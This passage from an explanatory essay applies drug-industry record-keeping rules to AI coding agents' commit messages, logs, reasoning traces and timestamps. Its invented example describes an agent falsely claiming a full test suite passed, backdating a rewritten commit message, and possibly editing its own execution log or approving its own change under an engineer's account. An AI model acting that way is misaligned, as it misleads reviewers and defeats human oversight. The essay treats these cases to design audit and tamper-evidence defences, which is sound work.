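The second weakness is that the agent may be able to edit the execution log. The log is good evidence because the model doesn't write it, but many agents can run any command on the machine they work on. If the log is in an ordinary folder there, the agent can change the record of its own actions. The team leader at Huons had the same sort of access to the camera timestamps. The log therefore has to be stored somewhere the agent can't write to.

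Version control offers some protection against later changes to the record. Git computes each commit's identifier from its contents, its message, its dates and the previous commit's identifier. If somebody rewrites the message, the identifier changes, and anyone who kept the old one can tell that the commit was altered. The identifier can't reveal that a message was false from the start. The dates come from the clock of the computer that made the commit, so proving the time requires something more, such as a trusted time-stamp.

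### Which record is the original for which claim

In GMP, the original record is the one that first captured the information, so its form varies. FDA explains that if a pH meter's first record is a printed paper slip, the firm must keep the slip. An infrared spectrometer instead writes a data file that an analyst can reprocess, and a printout can't replace that file.

A change rationale mixes several kinds of information, so it has several original records. It helps to split the rationale into claims about what changed, what the agent checked, why it made the change, and what will happen as a result.

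The two saved versions of the file are the original record of what changed. Anyone can recompute the diff from them, and a sentence such as "lowered the threshold to 0.80" would only describe the diff. The log adds the time of the edit, 14:02, which the file versions lack. The value 0.80 also needs context, as FDA's "23" needed its "mg". A lower threshold deletes more documents in this filter, but it would delete fewer in a filter that scored how different two documents are and deleted pairs below the threshold. A reader therefore needs the filter's code or documentation to know whether lowering the threshold to 0.80 deletes more documents or fewer.

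The original record of what the agent checked is the test runner's output, as captured in the log at 14:04. The agent's statement "Full test suite passes" is a poor transcription of that output. It resembles a worksheet entry copied from scrap paper, but here the first record is the better one, because a program wrote it at the time of the test, while the agent wrote the copy about its own work.

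No instrument records the reason for the change. The instruction is an original record of what the engineer wanted, which may not be why the agent made the change. The reasoning trace may contain text about the filter that the agent wrote before the edit. The commit message contains the reason the agent gave afterwards.

An agent often produces a trace of intermediate text before it writes its commit message. PIC/S asks for what influenced the decision at the time, so it is hard to justify keeping the message and discarding the trace. There is a case for treating the commit message alone as the original, since an analyst's signed note is the record of why she reprocessed a chromatogram, but she has no transcript of her thoughts to keep. The trace can't be treated as a record of the cause either, because experiments on faithfulness have found traces that omit things that affected the answer.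 The commit message is the original record of the reason the agent gave, and the trace is the original record of the text it produced beforehand. Neither is an original record of the reason itself, in the way that a balance printout is an original record of a weight.

A statement about what a change will do is a forecast. "Improves duplicate removal" could be either a reason or a forecast. If it means that the filter will now catch more true duplicates, nobody had observed that at 14:06. At 0.80 the filter will certainly delete at least as many documents as before, but any extra ones could be duplicates or merely similar. A forecast can be prompt, signed and legible but still wrong, because its accuracy depends on what the filter does later. This is one reason the European change-control rules ask for an evaluation after the change is in place.

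So only the claims about what changed and what the agent checked record observed events. ALCOA was built for claims of this kind, and they are the half of a rationale that a reader can most easily verify without trusting the agent. The message in the example omits what changed, which the diff shows, and is wrong about what the agent checked.

A company also has to decide which of these items are records. Under the FDA guidance, data become a CGMP record when a firm generates them to satisfy a CGMP requirement, and the retention rules apply only to such records. Most software teams have no equivalent rule, so they treat the log as a record only when someone needs it. A team that wants to rely on rationales has to designate the originals beforehand, or the default settings will delete some of them.

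### How the originals disappear

Squashing commits can remove details from the record without anyone meaning harm. At 17:30 in the invented example, the merge tool makes a new commit whose diff shows the net effect of the afternoon's changes. Suppose the agent's second commit had set the threshold to 0.70 and the third had put it back to 0.80. The squashed diff would show only the change from 0.90 to 0.80, not the trial at 0.70. The new commit's message might be the three old messages combined, the pull-request title, or something the engineer typed while merging. Depending on the tool, the commit's date may also be 17:30, which would make the reason appear three and a half hours newer than it is.

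Under GMP, FDA wants a laboratory to save chromatography data after each injection or processing step instead of at the end of the whole set, and to capture aborted runs in the audit trail and justify them. If an analyst reprocesses a result, the laboratory has to keep every version for review, not just the last one.

Programmers squash commits to keep the history easy to search, since an agent can produce forty commits in an afternoon, many of them repairs to its own mistakes. A team can still preserve the original record by keeping the squashed commit in the main history and the original branch in an archive, with a link between them. Some hosting services keep the old commits attached to the pull request. Git itself, by default, keeps commits that nothing points to for a few weeks and then may discard them. This resembles the temporary backups that a firm keeps in case of a crash, which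 FDA doesn't accept as the backup its rules require.

Logs disappear when retention settings delete them, often after 30 or 90 days, to save on storage and avoid keeping the passwords and customer data they can contain. In US drug law, the retention period depends on the product. Section 211.180 requires a firm to keep a batch's production records for at least a year after the batch expires, so tablets with a three-year shelf life need records for about four years. For the filter, the corresponding period would run for as long as anyone uses the model trained on the filtered data, plus a margin. A fault caused by missing training documents may not show up within 30 days, and the training run might not even have finished by then.

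A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context. When a long session approaches that limit, the surrounding software has the model summarise the session so far, then replaces the earlier text with the summary so the session can continue. This is called context compaction. The full text may survive on disk if the software saved it separately, but either way it is no longer in the model's context.

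This matters for any rationale that an agent writes late in a session. Suppose that, in the example, compaction took place at 16:00 and the agent drafted the pull-request description at 17:25. If the summary had changed "12 of 240 tests passed" to "tests pass", the agent would have nothing in its context with which to correct the commit message. It could write "all tests pass" in the description without contradicting anything in its context, and readers could not tell from the description that the claim came from a summary rather than the original result.

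Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants*, which sets rules for AI tools that contribute to the kernel, advises an assistant to write a bug fix in the session where it found the bug, because its reasoning context is still present and the fix will generally be better. Explanations ought to benefit in the same way. An agent that explains a change in a new session has only the files and any surviving notes, so its account is a reconstructed rationale even if the model is identical.

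### Whether a summary of the trace can be a true copy

Even a customer who saves everything may not have the raw reasoning trace, because several providers return only a summary, sometimes written by a second model, or no reasoning at all. They withhold the trace for commercial reasons, since competitors can train models on it, and for safety reasons, since it can contain material they would filter out of an answer.

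FDA expects a true copy to preserve the original's content and meaning, and also whether the record is static or allows the user to interact with it. A summary does not preserve all the content, because it leaves things out by design. It sometimes keeps the meaning, but someone has to compare it with the original to know, and the customer has only the summary.

WHO also accepts copies from a validated process without a signature on each one, so a provider could try to validate its summariser instead of signing each summary. That would be hard, because FDA says a firm that validates a computer system but not for its intended use cannot know whether the workflow runs correctly. A provider may well have tested its summaries for readability, or for whether they leak material it wants to withhold. To use them as evidence of why a change was made, it would have to test whether they keep every consideration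 that affected the decision, including the embarrassing ones, and publish how often they omit one.

FDA warns that an infrared spectrometer printout may exclude contaminants if it doesn't display the full spectrum. A summary of an agent's trace can leave out important information in the same way. Suppose the trace in the invented example had contained the sentence "fewer documents will make the run shorter, whether or not they are duplicates". A summary might read "The agent considered ways to shorten the run and adjusted the duplicate filter." That summary would be accurate, but it would omit what a reviewer most needed to know, which is that the agent had noted that removing documents would shorten the run even if they weren't duplicates.

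So a provider's summary is the kind of summary report that PIC/S warns people not to rely on alone. It is still worth keeping, because it may be the only text about the agent's reasons from before the commit, and an auditor should know if it disagrees with the commit message. The file should label it as a summary, name the provider and record when it arrived. If the provider keeps the raw trace and lets an auditor read it, the summary can serve as a guide to the original. If the provider has deleted the trace, the original no longer exists, and the summary does not become the original just because it is the oldest record left.

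Some providers give the customer an encrypted trace to send back with the next request, so that the model can continue its earlier reasoning. The customer then holds a complete original but can't read it. FDA allows a firm to keep electronic records in their original format only if suitable reading equipment is readily available. For an encrypted trace, that equipment includes the decryption key, which the provider holds.

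The Linux kernel documentation's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* asks contributors to include their prompts if a short set of prompts produced most of the code. For longer sessions, it asks for a summary of the prompts and of the help that resulted. This is sensible for patch review, since a busy reviewer has no time to read a six-hour conversation. It would be a poor rule for retaining records, because long sessions are where a later instruction may have overridden an earlier one.

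### Traces that are too long or too odd to read

A company that has the full trace can still fail on legibility. In GMP, legibility once referred to handwriting. PIC/S asks for information that is readable and unambiguous, and a trace can fail both requirements even when it is clearly printed.

The usual problem with legibility is length. If an agent's session produces 300,000 words of reasoning and tool output, a person who reads 250 words a minute would need 20 hours to read it all, for a change that may have taken the agent one afternoon. Nobody will do that for a routine edit, so the text as a whole is illegible even though each line can be read.

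Length alone needn't disqualify a record, because a reader rarely needs all of it. Laboratories manage huge instrument files by going straight to the run in question. An index that ties each commit to the stretch of log and trace that preceded it would let reviewers do the same with an agent's session. To check the 14:06 message, a reviewer would open the section from 14:00 to 14:06, find the edit and the test run, and perhaps read two pages.

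Odd language is more difficult. Some models rewarded in training only for correct final answers have produced traces that switch between languages or use familiar words in unfamiliar ways. A reviewer can ask another model to explain such a passage, but this is less reliable than using software to display a chromatography file, which is also unreadable to the naked eye. The software draws the same curve from the same data every time, and a laboratory can validate it against known samples. A model's paraphrase of a strange passage is a guess at its meaning, and there is rarely a known answer to test it against.

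The kernel's guidelines call for disclosure even of translation, listing a changelog (the explanation that accompanies a patch) as an example of tool-generated content if someone used a tool to translate it from another language. The same treatment suits a paraphrased trace. The original passage stays in the file, and the paraphrase goes beside it with the name of the model that wrote it. A reviewer who can't understand the original records that it is unreadable. If the only stated reason for a change is in an unreadable passage, the change effectively has no stated reason.

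### Who made the change

In the invented example, suppose the agent works under the engineer's account. Git stores an author name and a committer name for each commit, and takes both from settings on the computer that makes the commit. All three commits therefore carry the engineer's name, although she typed none of them and may not have been present when they were made.

FDA's objection to shared logins applies almost directly to an agent working on a person's account. When people share credentials, a login no longer identifies a unique individual, and the system doesn't conform to the CGMP rules. If an engineer and an agent share an account, a later reader can't tell which of them chose 0.80. This matters because the engineer can be asked about the choice and may remember it.

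One could reply that the engineer is responsible for whatever happens under her account, so the record should name her. The Linux kernel project treats responsibility in roughly this way. Each patch carries a "Signed-off-by" line, in which a person certifies the Developer Certificate of Origin, a statement about their right to submit the code. Under the current kernel documentation, AI agents may not add this line. A human must review the AI-generated code, sign, and take full responsibility for the contribution.

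The rule settles who is answerable, but not who wrote the code or the explanation. GMP calls for records of both accountability and authorship, as in WHO's rule that a scribe's record must name the scribe and the person whose work is recorded. Crediting everything to the engineer falsely implies that she witnessed a test run.

Giving the agent its own account is an improvement, but a company can easily recreate the problem there. If thirty engineers send their agents' work through one account called "coding-bot", the name on a commit narrows the author down to a piece of software and thirty possible requesters. To attribute a change properly, somebody reading it later needs:

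- the model and its exact version, since a provider can change which model a product name refers to;
- the agent software around the model, which decides what text the model receives and what goes into the log;
- the instructions, including standing ones that the requester didn't write and may never have read;
- the tools that the agent could use, and what they had permission to change;
- the person who requested the work;
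- the person who approved it, if anyone did, and when;
- a session identifier that leads to the log.

The standing instructions are easy to forget. Suppose the company had told all its agents to run only the fast tests during working hours. The agent that ran the 12 tests would then have been following a rule instead of taking a shortcut, although "full test suite" would be just as false. The remedy would also be different, because someone would have to fix the instruction, and the work of every other agent that follows it would be suspect.

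FDA expects firms to keep a list of authorised people and their access privileges for each CGMP computer system. For an agent, that list should record what its account could do on the day of the change, because permissions change over time. FDA allows shared read-only accounts for viewing data, but not shared accounts for actions such as a second person's review. An agent that can use the engineer's account can, in principle, also approve the change. If it does, the project's history will record a human approval, and nothing in the commit will show that no human took part.

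### Labels for AI-written work

The most visible attempt to label AI-made changes took place in the Linux kernel and lasted less than a year. In December 2025 the kernel developer Sasha Levin proposed documentation that included an "Assisted-by" trailer, a "name: value" line at the end of a commit message. The trailer listed the agent's name, the model version and any specialised analysis tools. Van Assche (2026) quoted the proposal in March and pointed out that checkpatch, the kernel's patch-checking script, flagged the new tag.

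By the summer, some maintainers wanted less detail. Brauner (2026), in *[PATCH RFC] coding-assistants*, objected that the project's history had begun to work as free advertising for AI companies, and that nobody could say what the model names were for. He would have preferred to drop disclosure altogether. Corbet (2026), who maintains the kernel's documentation, recalled two purposes for the names. Developers could use them to find commits that a model might have tainted if a court ruled against it in a copyright case, or if it turned out to favour a certain kind of security flaw. He would not predict whether either use would prove useful.

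Corbet's second purpose is similar to a drug recall, in which a firm traces every batch that used a faulty ingredient. Such tracing works only if the label is specific. A version that Corbet later signed off, Brauner's *[PATCH] coding-assistants* (2026), cut the tag to "Assisted-by: LLM", with room for analysis tools. Reviewers could still see that a patch deserved extra care, but they could no longer use the tag to find every patch that a bad model had helped write. Naming models was also a practical problem because, as Theodore Ts'o noted (quoted in Carvalho Chehab, 2026), some developers use unreleased products whose names may not be public.

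Others wanted to know what the AI had done. One suggestion, which Brauner (2026) quotes in a reply, was to add a comment to the tag, using a scale from translating the commit message to "everything and I have no clue what any in here does". Ryabitsev (2026) had set up his agent to write "Assisted-by: LLM [design, codegen, tests]" and reported that this was pretty easy. Such a list is more useful than the model's name for judging a rationale, provided it separates the explanation from the code. A person may write a patch by hand and then ask a generative AI tool to write the changelog, an example given in the kernel's guidelines. The model then has the finished patch but not the reason for it, so any reason it supplies is inferred from the diff.

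Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026) reports that the Maintainers Summit, a yearly meeting of about 30 developers, agreed on 8 October 2026 to deprecate the tag. Only 1,884 of the 18,533 changesets in the Linux 7.3 cycle carried it by the seventh release candidate, although Dave Airlie, who maintains the graphics code, guessed that about 90% of contributors now use language models. Some contributors kept quiet because they feared a backlash, while others had never read the rule. Corbet had said in July that simple ignorance was one of the biggest reasons for the gaps.

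A missing tag was weak evidence that a patch had been written without AI help. If AI tools helped with half of the changesets and every tag was truthful, about 9,270 changesets were AI-assisted. Some 7,380 of those had no tag, making up 44% of the 16,649 untagged changesets. Learning that a patch had no tag would therefore have lowered a reader's estimate of the chance of AI help only from 50% to 44%. The half is a guess. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel reviewer steps down from memory management duties* quotes Lorenzo Stoakes, who has given up part of his reviewing work on the kernel's memory management, as saying that low-quality AI patches were "pretty much half of what I see, if not more". However, he was describing submissions, while the count above covers accepted changes.

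Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, defended the decision by arguing that contributors should understand what they submit, whatever tools they used. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* notes that the separate guidelines on generated content would not change. They ask contributors to disclose which tools they used, which parts the tools affected and how they tested the result. The summit suggested putting this information in the cover letter, a message that introduces a set of patches. Kubernetes, another large open-source project, may have made a similar choice earlier. A Fedora forum post, *Bad example?*, says that Kubernetes bars the tag from commit messages and wants the information in the pull-request description.

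Moving disclosure out of the commit and into a cover letter or pull request description lets people explain themselves in full sentences, which is probably more useful to the reviewer. It is worse for later readers, because the commit message travels with the code, while the cover letter stays in a mailing-list archive and the description stays with the hosting service.

Kernel commit messages may also soon have more authors. Hackaday's *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (2026) reports that the developer Jakub Kicinski has secured a budget for using Meta's language models to review patches and to create and edit commit messages. If an agent drafts a message, its user corrects it and a reviewing model then polishes it, the final text has three authors. The last of them may never have had access to the session in which the change was made. An audit trail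 would keep all three versions, but Git keeps only the one that somebody commits.

Labels may work better at a company that runs its own agents than they have for the kernel. Kernel contributors work for many employers or for none, and they use whatever tools they like on machines the project can't see. A company can have the software around its agents write the attribution fields into each commit, with a link to the log, so that nobody has to remember a rule or volunteer the information. Drug firms get attribution from the login for the same reason. The software can fill in the model, the tools, the session and the account that made the request. But if an engineer dictates a reason and the agent types it, the software can't identify who supplied it, so the company still depends on someone to report that honestly.

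Build provenance, which many software firms already use, is a signed statement of which build system produced a package from which source code. The company in the example could use it to show that its training job used the squashed commit from 17:30, but would still need the session log to find out who or what had picked 0.80.

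## Proving when a rationale was written

The agent's own computer timestamped the commit message in the invented example at 14:06. A reader who wants to rely on the message needs to know whether the agent wrote it before the edit, during the work or after the tests, because the timing affects what the message can prove.

### Plan, trace and summary

A plan is text written before the change. Suppose the agent had written at 14:01, "lower the duplicate threshold to shorten the run, then run all 240 tests". If the company can show that this text existed before the edit at 14:02, then nobody fitted the reason to the test results, and the engineer had at least a chance to refuse the change. But a plan is not evidence of what the agent did next, and the agent ran only 12 of the 240 tests in this one.

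A reasoning trace builds up while the agent works, so no single timestamp covers all of it. For example, a passage written at 14:01 might precede an edit, one from 14:03 might fall between the edit and the tests, and one from 14:05 might follow both, which makes it effectively a summary. A reader therefore has to compare the time of each passage with the time of the action it explains. Within a single response this is easy, because a model produces text in order, so reasoning that appears before an edit was written before it. This order shows what the model had put into words before it acted, but not whether those words influenced the edit.

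An agent writes a summary, such as a commit message or pull-request description, after making the change. By then it has the results, so the summary can describe the whole job, including surprises that no plan could have mentioned. A summary is weaker evidence than a plan of why the agent made the change, because the agent can pick a reason that suits the outcome. A summary is acceptable if readers can recognise it as one, but presenting it as a plan is equivalent to backdating a worksheet.

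### The GMP rule on time

Drug firms that keep electronic records for FDA come under part 11 of the agency's regulations. Section 11.10(e) of eCFR's *Controls for closed systems* requires secure, computer-generated, time-stamped audit trails that "independently record the date and time of operator entries and actions". Changes must not obscure earlier information, and the firm must keep the trail for at least as long as the record. Buta's *What 21 CFR Part 11 §11.10(e) Actually Requires of an Audit Trail* notes that the clause has been in force since 1997 and that many teams reduce it to logging who changed what, with a timestamp. That version omits "independently", the hardest part to satisfy.

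The US clause doesn't mention reasons, but PIC/S (2021) and WHO both expect them in the audit trail. The draft revision of Annex 11, the PIC/S and EU annex on computerised systems, goes further and would have software prompt the user for a reason whenever a value changes. The trade-press item *EMA* gives the last quarter of 2026 as the target date for the final text.

Under the 2021 PIC/S guide, ordinary users should not be able to change system clocks or delete files, and firms should synchronise the clocks of connected systems. A small clock error can reverse the recorded order of events. If the computer that logs commits runs three minutes slow, it will date the 14:06 commit to 14:03, and the tests at 14:04 will seem to have come afterwards. The draft PIC/S annex would allow only an administrator with no part in GMP work to change the system time, and the audit trail would record each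 change.

PIC/S also warns about systems that give several steps the same time or record nothing until all the steps are finished. Its example is adding four raw materials to a mixing vessel. If the order of addition is critical to the process, each addition needs its own time-stamped entry; otherwise, one entry is enough for all four. The squashed commit at 17:30 records one time for a whole afternoon's work. Order is critical there too, because a test that ran before the last edit to the filter did not test the final filter.

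Time zones can also cause errors. PIC/S suggests that global systems may have to record them, and Git stores an offset from Coordinated Universal Time (UTC) with each date. But one version of Git's *Date Formats* describes Central European Time as two hours ahead of UTC, which is the offset for Central European Summer Time.

### What "independently" means for an agent

Section 11.10 doesn't define "independently". The meaning is clear enough for an analyst at a chromatography workstation, because she decides when to inject the sample but the software records the time automatically, and she can't rewrite the software. An agent can often rewrite the software that writes its execution log if they share a machine and an account, and it may also be able to reset the clock. The agent is then both the operator and, in PIC/S terms, the administrator.

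An agent with write access to the repository can replace the rationale, and the history that should show the replacement is stored in the same repository.

A record of time is independent of an agent if it meets roughly these conditions:

- the time comes from a clock that the agent can't set;
- the agent holds no password or key for the place where the log is stored;
- every tool call passes through the recording software, so the agent can't act without creating an entry;
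- the people who administer the log have no stake in the agent's work.

A company can largely achieve the first three with a gateway, which is a program on a separate machine between the agent and its tools. When the agent requests a file edit, the gateway logs the request, makes the edit and logs the result. It should send each entry straight to permanent storage, because PIC/S regards temporary storage on an instrument's own computer as an opportunity to delete or manipulate data. A gateway still doesn't record everything. For example, if the agent starts a script in the background, the gateway records the command but not the edits the script makes later.

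For the fourth condition, PIC/S would not let quality-control supervisors administer their own laboratory's systems, and prefers someone from IT. At an AI developer, the security team could run the log for the team that builds the training pipeline. PIC/S lets one person at a small firm hold both roles, with a separate account for each, if the firm records and approves everything that person does as administrator. This allowance would suit a start-up with five employees. The condition also has to cover any agents the administrators use, since an agent with the security team's privileges could edit the log as easily as a member of the team.

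### Why Git's dates fall short

Git keeps two dates for each commit. The author date is meant to show when someone wrote the change, and the committer date when someone last recorded it in the history. Both normally come from the local clock. However, Git's manual states that a setting on the user's machine can replace either date, and the commit command has an option that overrides the author date. These features have honest uses, such as importing an old project with its original dates, but they also let a user record a false date that looks the same as a true one.

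Amending a commit can make its message look older than it is, even when no one means to deceive. By default, Git keeps the original author date and updates only the committer date. If someone commits at 14:06 and openly rewrites the message at 16:40, Git's standard history view shows only the 14:06 author date.

Because Git's identifiers are chained, anyone who kept an old one can detect a rewrite, but on an agent's working branch there may be nobody except the agent who kept one. Many teams forbid rewriting on the main branch, but the 14:06 message doesn't get there until the merge at 17:30, so the agent can change the message freely for almost three and a half hours. FDA does not accept storage that allows someone to manipulate an electronic record without creating a permanent record of the manipulation, and a private branch allows this.

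A signed commit can carry a false date. A digital signature shows that whoever made it held a particular secret key. The signature covers the commit's date, but the signer can set that date to any time. If the agent can use the engineer's key, it can create a correctly signed commit at 16:40 that is dated 14:06.

A hosting service's record of when it received a commit is better evidence than the commit's own timestamp, which the client supplies. But agents often commit for hours before pushing anything, so the recorded time may be much later than the work. A team that has every commit pushed immediately gets a rough independent time for each one with almost no extra effort, provided the service keeps those records.

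### From a hash to a transparency log

Stronger evidence starts with a cryptographic hash, a function that turns text of any length into a short, fixed-length string. The common SHA-256 function produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same text always produces the same string, and changing even one comma produces a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find a second text with the same SHA-256 hash. Under the draft Annex 11, a firm that signs an electronic record on paper can print the record's hash on the signature page. If anyone edits the file later, its hash will no longer match the printed one.

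A hash has no date, and an agent that can replace a rationale can also replace a hash stored beside it. In a hash chain, each log entry includes the hash of the entry before it:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁ ‖ rₙ)

Here rₙ is the new record, H is the hash function, and ‖ joins two pieces of text end to end. If someone alters record 3, h₃ and every later hash change. The chain fixes the order of entries much as numbered pages do in a bound notebook. But a person who controls the whole chain can recompute every hash from h₃ onwards, so someone outside has to hold an original copy of one of the later hashes to detect the change.

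A time-stamping authority can do this. Adams, Cain and colleagues (2001), in *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)*, set out the standard method, usually known as RFC 3161:

1. The company's log computes the hash of a record and sends it to the authority, ideally with a nonce, a large random number that the log uses only once.
2. The authority checks that the hash has the right length for its type. It never sees the record.
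3. The authority adds the time in UTC and a unique serial number, then signs the result with a key that it uses for nothing else. The signed result is called a token.
4. The company checks the signature, the hash and the nonce, and files the token with the record.

A company sends the time-stamping authority only a hash of each log, so it can time-stamp logs that contain customer data. The standard also allows a company to run its own authority, but an outsider then has to trust the company's clock.

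Agents can take two actions so close together that these tokens can't show which came first. A token may state its accuracy. Unless the authority guarantees the order of its tokens, two tokens prove an order only if their times differ by more than the sum of their accuracies. Suppose one token dates the plan to 14:01:59 and another dates the edit to 14:02:00, each accurate to within one second. The times differ by one second and the accuracies add up to two, so either could have come first. A hash chain shows that the plan was recorded before the edit, because the entry for the edit contains the hash of the entry for the plan.

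A transparency log lets outsiders check that its operator hasn't altered or removed entries. The log arranges its entries in a Merkle tree by hashing them in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, until a single root hash remains. Proving that one rationale is among a million entries takes about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. A similar proof shows that today's tree contains yesterday's tree unchanged. Independent witnesses can sign each root so that the operator can't show an auditor one version of the log and everyone else another.

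The times recorded in a log of this kind are not necessarily reliable. Rekor is the public log of Sigstore, an open-source project for signing software. According to its documentation, the times in the first version of Rekor came from an internal clock and sat outside the append-only structure, so someone could change them without detection. With the second version, users get a signed time from a separate authority. NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing* describes a tool called AICR that does not sign to the new log if no such authority is available. A company also has to decide how to handle rationales during an outage. It could let the agent keep working and hold back the merge until the signed time arrives.

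Hashes and tokens reveal that a text has changed, but they don't preserve the original wording. A company needs append-only storage to do that, where new files can be added but old ones can't be overwritten or deleted until a set date. PIC/S similarly says that portable drives used for backups should not allow deletion.

### A rationale altered at 16:40

Suppose the company in the invented example has a gateway that chains its entries, obtains a token for each one and copies everything to append-only storage. The hashes in this table are also invented, and shortened to four characters.

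| Time | Record | Hash of previous entry | Hash of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:02 | Edit: threshold from 0.90 to 0.80 | 0b6d | 81c4 |
| 14:04 | Test output: 12 run, 12 passed | 81c4 | 5e07 |
| 14:06 | Message: "improves duplicate removal; full test suite passes" | 5e07 | 3f9a |

At 16:40 the agent rewrites the message in the repository as "0.90 was missing near-duplicates; full test suite passes" and sets both Git dates to 14:06, so the dates show no sign of the change.

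A month later an auditor checks the message. She hashes the new text together with the previous hash, 5e07. The result is c27e, but the log entry and the authority's token from 14:06 both contain 3f9a, so there is no evidence that the new text existed at 14:06. She opens the copy in append-only storage and finds the original wording.

The agent could have requested a token for the new text, but that token would have carried the time 16:40. If the agent had somehow reached the chain and recomputed it, none of the entries from 14:06 onwards would match the tokens already issued. Removing the 14:06 entry wouldn't work either, because the next entry contains 3f9a.

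The auditor has learned only that someone wrote the new reason after the date on it, and the reason might still be true. A mismatch doesn't prove deceit either, because a tool that rewraps long lines also changes the hash. If the gateway had hashed whole commits instead of messages, the squash at 17:30 would have produced a mismatch for all three commits. To see whether the explanation itself changed, the auditor has to compare the two texts, which she can do only because the company kept the first one.

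### What the logging costs

Saving every prompt, tool result and trace is inexpensive because text takes up little space. A session of 300,000 words is about 2 megabytes. Suppose a company runs 1,000 sessions of that size every working day, or 250,000 a year, and keeps each log for five years. The archive levels off at 2.5 terabytes. At an assumed price of 2.3 cents per gigabyte per month, storage costs about $690 a year, or roughly 0.3 cents for each session.

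Careless logging can raise this cost a lot. The software around an agent typically sends the whole conversation back to the model at every step. If the log saves each request in full, a 200-step session averaging 1 megabyte per request takes up 200 megabytes, and the annual bill rises to $69,000. The company can avoid most of that by saving each message once and referring to it afterwards by its hash. For large files, such as the training data, the company can log only the hashes, as long as nobody deletes the files.

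Time-stamping adds little cost. The company could gather the entries from all its sessions into one Merkle tree every minute and time-stamp only the root. That takes 1,440 time-stamp tokens a day, however many agents it runs. Each record's time would then be accurate only to about a minute, but the chain would still preserve the order. Sigstore lists public time-stamping authorities and offers software for running a private one. Public logs are also getting cheaper to operate. Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA* gives lower running costs as a reason for the redesign, and NVIDIA attributes the savings to static files and to starting a new section of the log each year and freezing the old one.

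Confidentiality is probably the more serious problem. If an agent prints a password or a customer's address, append-only storage will keep it for years. The company can encrypt each session with its own key and destroy the key if the law requires it to delete the data. The hashes and tokens survive, but nobody can read the text any more, so the decision to destroy a key needs its own record. Very short texts also need a random value added before hashing. Otherwise, anyone who suspects that a record is just "yes" or "no" can hash both words and see which matches.

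### What a time-stamp leaves open

Adams and colleagues describe a time-stamp as evidence that something existed before a given time, so a text could be much older than its time-stamp. A time-stamp is therefore enough to catch backdating, but not a record prepared too early, like the pre-signed maintenance forms at Tentamus. An agent could write "all tests pass" at 14:03, before running any, and get a valid time-stamp. To show that a text is no older than the tests, its author has to include something nobody could have known beforehand, such as the hash of the test output.

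A token also doesn't show that the text was the only version. The authority leaves the requester's identity out of its tokens, so an agent could stamp five different rationales at 14:06 and later present whichever one suited the outcome. An auditor would find the other four in a gateway log of the whole session. Finding them with a public log alone would be harder. NVIDIA notes that the second version of Rekor has no search index, so she would need the company's own list of what it had submitted.

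None of these measures tests whether the text is true. In the invented example, the original 14:06 message matches its hash, its place in the chain and its token, but its claim about the full test suite is false.

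## Checking a rationale against the change and the execution log

A rationale can have a reliable timestamp and still misdescribe the work. Anyone with the diff and the execution log can check part of its accuracy by comparing it with the change and looking for the tests the agent claimed to have run. Neither check requires judging why the agent acted as it did.

### Going through the claims

The research lab Transluce (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, published a procedure for this comparison. Transluce wrote it as instructions for a language model that judges coding sessions, but a person can follow it too. Adapted to a change rationale, it goes roughly like this:

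1. List every statement about what the agent did, what it checked or what now works. Split compound statements, because half of one may be true. Leave out plans, estimates labelled as estimates, and admissions that something is unverified.
2. For each claim, find the artefact that would show it, such as the diff, the log entry for a command, or the command's output.
3. Mark the claim as supported if the artefact shows what the agent claimed, and contradicted if it shows something else. Mark it unsupported if the agent reported a result that it never observed, such as passing tests when the log contains no test run.

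*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) used two further rules that are worth adopting. Evidence counts only if it concerns the same object, conditions and version as the claim. If the relevant records are missing, the claim stays unresolved. For example, the absence of a test run from a complete log suggests that the agent didn't run the tests, but if the company's retention settings deleted the log after 30 days, a reader can't tell whether the tests ran.

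In the invented example, the agent's commit message at 14:06 was "improves duplicate removal; full test suite passes". It contains four claims.

| Claim | Artefact | What the artefact shows | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent ran tests | Execution log, 14:04 | One test run | Supported |
| Those tests passed | Test output | 12 run, 12 passed | Supported |
| The run covered the full suite | Test output and the project's list of tests | 12 of 240 tests | Contradicted |
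| The change improves duplicate removal | A comparison of the filter's output before and after | The log contains no such comparison | Unsupported |

The 12 passes are real, but they are weak evidence about the other 228 tests. If exactly one of the 240 tests would have failed, a random choice of 12 would include it 5% of the time. If three would have failed, the chance of including at least one is about 14%. The agent may have chosen the tests most relevant to the filter, which would improve the odds, but a reader can't tell from the message that it made a selection.

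Transluce counts a claim as overselling only if the agent could easily have given an accurate report. Here it could have, since "12 of 240 tests run, all passed" was in its own log. A vague caveat wouldn't have helped, because Transluce's rules require a caveat to name the specific gap. An invitation to report any problems, for example, does not cover an unrun test suite.

A reviewer also needs to work from the diff to the text, since a list of claims can't show what the agent left out. The message never mentions that the threshold went from 0.90 to 0.80. Omissions can be serious. *CodeFuse-CommitEval* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 2018 attack on the JavaScript library event-stream. According to the paper, the message for the malicious commit described a routine update, and every claim in such a message could be true, but the diff added a dependency with a hidden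 backdoor for stealing Bitcoin wallet keys.

The marks apply only to the version the agent tested. If the squashed commit from 17:30 keeps the old message, the reviewer has to look for a test run after the afternoon's last edit.

### What 23,247 pull requests showed

Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, automated a crude version of the comparison with the diff. They took closed pull requests by five coding agents from GitHub projects with more than 100 stars, and kept those with permissive licences and one of the six commonest types of task. For each of the 23,247 that remained, they calculated a similarity score between the description and the change:

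similarity = 0.3 × scope + 0.4 × files + 0.3 × task

Scope measures whether the length of the description suits the amount of code changed. Files measures whether the agent modified the kinds of file the description mentions, such as tests or documentation. Task measures whether the wording suits the type of work, such as a bug fix. Files has the largest weight because it gives the most concrete evidence. For example, if a description reports new tests but the agent changed no test file, the description does not match the change.

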